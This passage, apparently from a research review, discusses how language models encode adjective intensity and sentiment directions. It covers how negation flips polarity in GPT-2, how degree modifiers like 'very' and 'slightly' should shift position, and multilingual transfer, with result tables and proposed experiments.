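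There is some evidence that context shifts words' positions along the direction. When Garí Soler and Apidianaki used one sentence instead of ten, the rankings got worse, especially if the sentence was chosen at random. So the stable order depends partly on averaging over sentences, and a single occurrence of a word is a less reliable guide to its intensity.

### Negation

Negation should move a word to the other side of a polarity axis. Tigges and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small with 27 examples, such as "You never fail" and "Don't doubt it". They compared the negated word's position along the sentiment direction at layers 1 and 10, and counted how often it changed sides.

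| Direction from | Positions that flipped | Median size of the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 100% | 86% |
| DAS | 96% | 107% |
| K-means | 96% | 69% |
| Difference of means | 89% | 45% |
| PCA | 78% | 44% |

At layer 1, a word's position mostly reflects the word itself, and by layer 10 it also reflects the sentence. This is better evidence of sensitivity to context than the BERT rankings, though it concerns only polarity. Testing the same words without negation would be a useful control, because some might switch sides even in sentences such as "You always fail" if the model changes how it represents sentiment between the two layers.

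If a 100 percent flip means a mirror image, the DAS result suggests that negation turns a word into its opposite, while the PCA result suggests a milder change. A mirror image would be wrong for many adjectives. If "horrible" is at −3 and "awesome" is at +3, "not horrible" would have the same position as "awesome", although people usually use it to mean barely acceptable. The experiment did not compare mild words with strong ones, so it can't show whether the order holds under negation.

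*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) compared activations at the last token of a phrase with and without "not" before it, and found a consistent direction for "not" in the early layers. Attention in those layers seems to carry information about "not" to the phrase, and later layers matter little. But adding a fixed vector for "not" cannot by itself explain the change in polarity, because negation has to move "good" down the polarity axis and "bad" up it.

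### Slightly, very and extremely

Degree modifiers raise the same difficulty. According to *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, a survey by Cliff in 1959 found that people treat adverbs such as "slightly" and "extremely" as multipliers of an adjective's intensity. Suppose "slightly" multiplies by 0.5 and "very" by 1.5:

| Adjective | Alone | With "slightly" | With "very" | Shift from "very" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
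| awesome | +4 | +2 | +6 | +2 |
| good | +2 | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| bad | −2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |

A fixed shift along the polarity axis cannot represent "very", which has to move "good" up and "bad" down. If a model follows the multiplier rule, "very" should move both words up by 1 on an intensity axis but move "awesome" up by 2, so the shift should grow with the intensity of the adjective.

The available tests are less direct. *Connecting degree and polarity* (2021) estimated the strength of modifiers from a model's predictions for a hidden word. It looked for short words that fit better before an answer such as "it is extremely good" than before "it is slightly good", then used those words to score other modifiers. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* also tested only outputs.

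Lorge and Pierrehumbert examined how adverbs change adjectives' activations, but they averaged the changes over 40 adjectives. If "very" moves positive and negative adjectives in opposite directions, averaging over both would cancel much of its effect on polarity. In their prediction test, the models could hardly recover a hidden adverb from the adjective alone. BERT did about twice as well when given the whole post, so the surrounding text evidently helps determine which modifier fits.

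No study appears to have measured where "slightly good", "good" and "very good" fall along an intensity direction derived from other words. The experiment would take little work, because the directions and the adjectives already exist. It would work in GPT-2 as well as BERT if the position is measured at the adjective, because the modifier comes first and GPT-2 can't use later words.

### The same direction in another language

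A scale that reflects meaning, not just familiarity with particular words, should carry over to a translation. Garí Soler and Apidianaki also tried one multilingual model in place of their separate models for English, French, Spanish and Greek. With the vector from a single positive pair, it ordered the DeMelo words less accurately in every language:

| Language | Separate model | Multilingual model |
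|---|---|---|
| English | 0.651 | 0.609 |
| French | 0.610 | 0.559 |
| Spanish | 0.658 | 0.614 |
| Greek | 0.564 | 0.517 |

These scores measure how well each model orders the words of a language, but not whether the languages share a direction. Tigges and colleagues found limited evidence that they might. They derived a sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4b from 60 English adjectives and applied it to the opening of *Harry Potter* in French, where the most extreme words looked plausibly positive or negative. They judged this by eye, and the result concerns polarity rather than degree. To test for a shared scale, an experimenter could build the intensity direction from English adjectives in a multilingual model and use it to rank the French ones, excluding words that look alike in the two languages.
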